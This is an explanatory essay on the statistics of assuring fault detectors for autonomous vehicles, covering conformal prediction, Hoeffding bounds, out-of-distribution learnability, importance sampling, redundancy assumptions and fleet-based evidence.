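In the last row, the conclusion comes entirely from the prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount, provided the tests use the software version that the claim covers. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. A strong prior would normally come from these, so the method is least useful for neural detectors, even though they have the greatest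 need for it.

A single failure can also greatly increase the amount of further testing needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows or blocks a driving command. The monitor can fail through a false alarm or a miss, but many logs record only that it failed. In one scenario, it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring 95% confidence then takes about 10 billion further correct decisions if the assessor ignores the type of mistake, but about 10 trillion if the assessor takes it into account.

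In the harshest version of the calculation, no further evidence can restore any confidence after a single miss. The assessor cannot rule out that an acceptable monitor would practically never make that kind of mistake, so the calculation treats the miss as proof that this monitor is not acceptable. Evidence that even good monitors occasionally make each kind of mistake avoids this result.

The usual calculation also assumes that successive decisions are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for possible dependence, confidence first rose with each success but eventually fell. A very long run without failures can mean that conditions were easy. For example, a detector's perfect performance through a dry summer is little evidence of how it will perform in frost.

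### A bound on the average number of mistakes

Antonante and colleagues, who use diagnostic graphs to trace disagreements between perception modules, also derived a guarantee for algorithms whose tests sometimes give wrong results. In each case, the algorithm labels every failure mode as active or inactive, so with 10 failure modes it can make between 0 and 10 mistakes.

Researchers can count the mistakes on N labelled cases and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far such an average is likely to be from its long-run value. With F failure modes and a permitted probability δ that the bound is wrong,

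long-run average ≤ observed average + F × √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

For 10 failure modes, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the added margin is 10 × √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.14 mistakes per case. If the algorithm averaged 0.30 mistakes per case in the test, its long-run average is at most 0.44 at that confidence level. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The bound is much less useful for rare faults. If one failure mode is active in 1 case out of 10,000 and the algorithm always misses it, the misses add only 0.0001 to the average, far less than the margin of 0.14. Reducing the margin to 0.0001 would take about 18 billion cases.

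Even for common faults, the published experiment was too small for a tight bound. With 16 failure modes and 165 test snapshots, the margin is about 1.7 mistakes per snapshot, which is larger than the best algorithm's error of about 1.1. The formula also requires independent cases from the same mixture of faults as future driving, but the snapshots all came from the same ten simulated scenarios.

### Capping false alarms is easier than capping misses

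Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false alarm probability, whatever the network inside the detector does. Suppose engineers collect the anomaly scores of 999 healthy windows and set the threshold at the tenth-highest. If the next healthy window comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, so the false alarm probability is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

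The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the data, as long as the old and new windows are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities.

This argument uses no faulty windows, so a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the guarantee and catch 1% of the faults. The theorem in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) therefore covers only false alarms, as does the guarantee in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot monitors whose developers set the threshold using successful runs.

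To limit the miss rate instead, engineers have to set the threshold using examples of faults. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that was calibrated on 50 unsafe runs and kept its measured miss rate below the theoretical limit. If engineers set the threshold at the lowest score among n faults, the next fault has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1) of scoring below it. The lowest limit this method can give is therefore about 2% with 50 faults, and a 1% limit requires 99 faults.

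The conformal guarantee requires fewer faults than the 299 of the counting formula because it holds only on average over all the sets of faults that engineers might have collected. With 99 faults, there is up to a 37% chance that the threshold they obtain misses more than 1% of faults. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 299 faults, as in the counting formula.

Frames from one drive are not independent examples. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore uses only the worst score from each recording, so each recording counts once, regardless of its length.

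Changes in weather can violate exchangeability. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied a related method, conformal risk control, to a version of the object detector YOLOv8. They allowed it to miss 20% of objects on average. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed about 19% in every condition of a dataset with fog, rain, snow and sand. It missed 25% in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions.

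On a second dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds set at night brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to drive. The vehicle also has to select the right threshold for the conditions, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not reliably identify fog.

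A conformal guarantee for a sensor fault detector would have the same problem. Engineers could calibrate it separately for each type of fault, but they would need enough examples of each, and rare faults have the fewest.

### When no learner can succeed

Training on healthy data alone avoids the need for examples of faults. Whether this can work in general is a question about detecting out-of-distribution data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 theorems on this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call the task learnable if, given enough healthy training data, some algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be.

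The task is not learnable if healthy and unfamiliar data can overlap. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a healthy speed signal is flat 10% of the time, when the car is on cruise control, and never contains spikes. There are two possible worlds:

- In one, every fault makes the signal flat. If half of the test windows are faulty, the best detector treats flat signals as faults and is wrong in 5% of windows.
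- In the other, every fault produces spikes. The best detector treats flat signals as healthy, spikes as faults, and is never wrong.

The healthy training data are identical in both worlds, so an algorithm must treat flat signals the same way in both. If it treats them as faults, it is wrong in 5% of windows in the world with spikes. If it treats them as healthy, it misses every fault in the other world and is wrong in 50% of windows. More healthy data do not help, because they contain no information about which world the car is in.

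Fang and colleagues proved that even without the overlap, the task is learnable for a standard type of neural network only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but a camera with millions of pixels can produce far too many different images for the result to be of practical use.

They also found conditions under which learning is possible, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. A black image from a dead sensor fits that description better than a slightly out-of-focus image. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

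Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of training data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount may depend on the case. Several tasks that are impossible to learn uniformly can be learned non-uniformly. This explains how detectors can work well in practice despite the theorems. The result is less helpful for a safety case, because a manufacturer that doesn't know which faults to expect can't tell in advance how much data will be enough.

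### A safety theorem with a broken assumption

Some researchers aim to keep the car safe when perception is wrong, without first identifying the cause. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) takes this approach with a simulated car that uses camera images to follow another vehicle and keep to its lane.

The researchers first drove the car in CARLA for three hours, in 20 kinds of weather, and recorded about 5,000 pairs of perception outputs and true positions. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, on these pairs to estimate which true positions could have produced each output. While the car is driving, the software picks the riskiest position in that range and treats it as true. For example, if the perception output is a gap of 30 metres and the range is 22 to 34, the car drives as if the gap were 22.

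Their theorem states that the car stays safe under two main conditions. The car must be safe when perception is perfect, and the range must always contain the true position. If the real gap in the example is 18 metres, the theorem does not apply.

The researchers tested 54 combinations of road, weather and steering program. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the ordinary camera software, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in the 45 combinations with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these (73%) safe and lengthened the average trip by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the range had failed to contain the true position.

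The theorem was correct, but it failed to protect the car in more than a quarter of the dangerous cases. On separate test data, the range contained the true position 91.2% of the time. Unless the misses were concentrated in a few drives, the true position would fall outside the range at some point in most drives, so some of the 33 successes may be due more to spare distance than to the theorem. Results could be even worse with a frozen camera, because the training data included bad weather but no broken sensors.

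### Making rare events common in a simulator

Accelerated testing creates rare events more often than they occur in real driving, then corrects for the difference. The correction, known as importance sampling, weights each simulated drive by its probability in real driving divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 drive out of 10,000, and the simulator produces it in 1 out of 10. Each simulated drive with the fault then counts as one thousandth of a drive. If 10,000 simulated drives contain 1,000 faults, and 10 of them lead to a crash, the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one in a million drives. At that rate, ordinary driving would take 10 million drives to produce 10 crashes.

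Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues introduced for vehicle testing in 2023, takes this further by training simulated road users to cause dangerous moments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) classes both this method and searches for critical scenarios as ways to actively expose failures. A search such as DriveFI's finds dangerous faults quickly, but without weights it doesn't show how often they would occur.

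The weights are accurate only if the real-world fault probabilities used to calculate them are accurate. If a fault occurs ten times as often as engineers think, the true rate of crashes from that fault is ten times the estimate. A fault with a simulated probability of zero never appears, however many drives the computer runs. Salako and Muhammad note that these methods typically need validated simulation models, fully specified priors or detailed data.

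The simulated vehicle also has to react as the real one would. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, warn that a control program can satisfy a safety limit in simulation and break it in use. Their method therefore bases the guarantee on tests in the real environment, so a poor simulator only increases the number of real trials needed. This is a safer way to use a simulator, but testing a fault detector this way again requires real faults.

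### Faults that nobody thought to inject

Engineers can inject 299 faults into recordings in an afternoon. If the detector catches them all, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it would catch at least 99% of the faults the same injection program generates. Applying this result to real driving assumes that real faults look like the injected ones and occur in similar proportions.

Suppose the detector catches 99.9% of injected faults, but 5% of real faults are unlike any of them, and it catches only half of those. Its detection rate on the road is 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 50%, or 97.4%, so it misses about 26 faults in 1,000 instead of one. Testing on more injected faults would not reveal the problem, but a small set of real faults might, since a detector at 97.4% would miss about eight out of 299.

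Testing only for listed hazards can also be misleading for other kinds of AI. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) asked language models to assess a lung nodule in written X-ray cases. GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in only 8% of cases, but in nearly all cases when asked to report everything significant.

### Two detectors that must fail independently

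Redundancy seems to sharply reduce the amount of testing needed. If two detectors each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. Under the formula, 29 faults are enough to support a 90% detection rate, so a short test of each detector appears to replace one long test.

The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the two detectors miss faults independently. With the correlation of 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between image classifiers, both detectors would miss 6.4% of faults. To show that the joint miss rate is below 1%, engineers have to test the pair together, which takes 299 faults again.

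Butler and Finelli made the same argument about separately written programs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs are independent.

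Experiments at lower reliability do show joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, even though different people had written them.

The assumption that failures are independent is easier to defend for hardware. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable for computers with separate housings and power supplies, though not provable. The lasers in two lidars with separate power supplies are unlikely to fail in the same minute, but fog can affect both lidars at once.

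### Driving only where the evidence applies

A manufacturer can also reduce the demands on the detector by limiting when and where the car drives itself. Suppose the safety case requires a fog detector to miss at most 0.1% of episodes, which takes 2,995 episodes without a miss to demonstrate. If the company uses weather forecasts to keep its cars off the road for 95% of foggy periods, the cars encounter a twentieth as much fog. The detector can then miss 2% of episodes for the same overall risk, which takes only 149 episodes without a miss to demonstrate.

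This assumes that fog the forecast misses is no harder to detect than other fog. Forecasts are likely to miss small, sudden patches, which the detector may also have the least time to catch. The company should therefore test the detector on fog that the forecast missed.

Some limits depend on the detector. For example, a rule that the car must stop when its cameras are blinded does not help if the car fails to detect this. Limits based on a map, the time of day or a weather forecast avoid this problem.

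Narrow operating limits also make the statistics more credible. Data from a fleet that drives only in one city, by day and in dry weather, come closer to the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires than data from cars sold for use everywhere. The guarantee holds only under those conditions, so the company needs new evidence whenever it changes them.

### Letting the fleet collect the evidence

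Large fleets encounter rare faults quickly. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars could drive as far in six weeks as 100 cars could in 12 years, and argues that widespread use will be the true test. At one fault per 10,000 hours, a million private cars each driving 300 hours a year would encounter 299 faults in under four days.

The public carries the risk while evidence accumulates. A staged release limits that risk by starting with a few vehicles and adding more as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe it as "confidence bootstrapping", in which past safe operation supports a claim about a limited period ahead. The claim depends on the next period resembling the last one, which is doubtful when a fleet expands from Arizona to Norway.

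Fleet monitoring also relies on random audits to find the faults that the detector missed. If a company counts only the faults that triggered an alarm, as in the recordings that Aslam and colleagues save, its measured detection rate is always 100%.

Updates add a further difficulty, because evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. If the manufacturer tests each version to 95% confidence and all of them are inadequate, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 51%. Tangri and Calliess deal with this by giving each test a share of a fixed total error. If the shares start at 2.5% and halve each time, the total never exceeds 5%. The first version would then have to detect all of 368 test faults to pass, and the tenth all of 988.

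Frequent updates leave little time to collect examples of rare faults. With monthly updates, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would encounter about 24 per version. Even if the detector caught all 24, that would only support a claim that it detects at least 88% of such faults.
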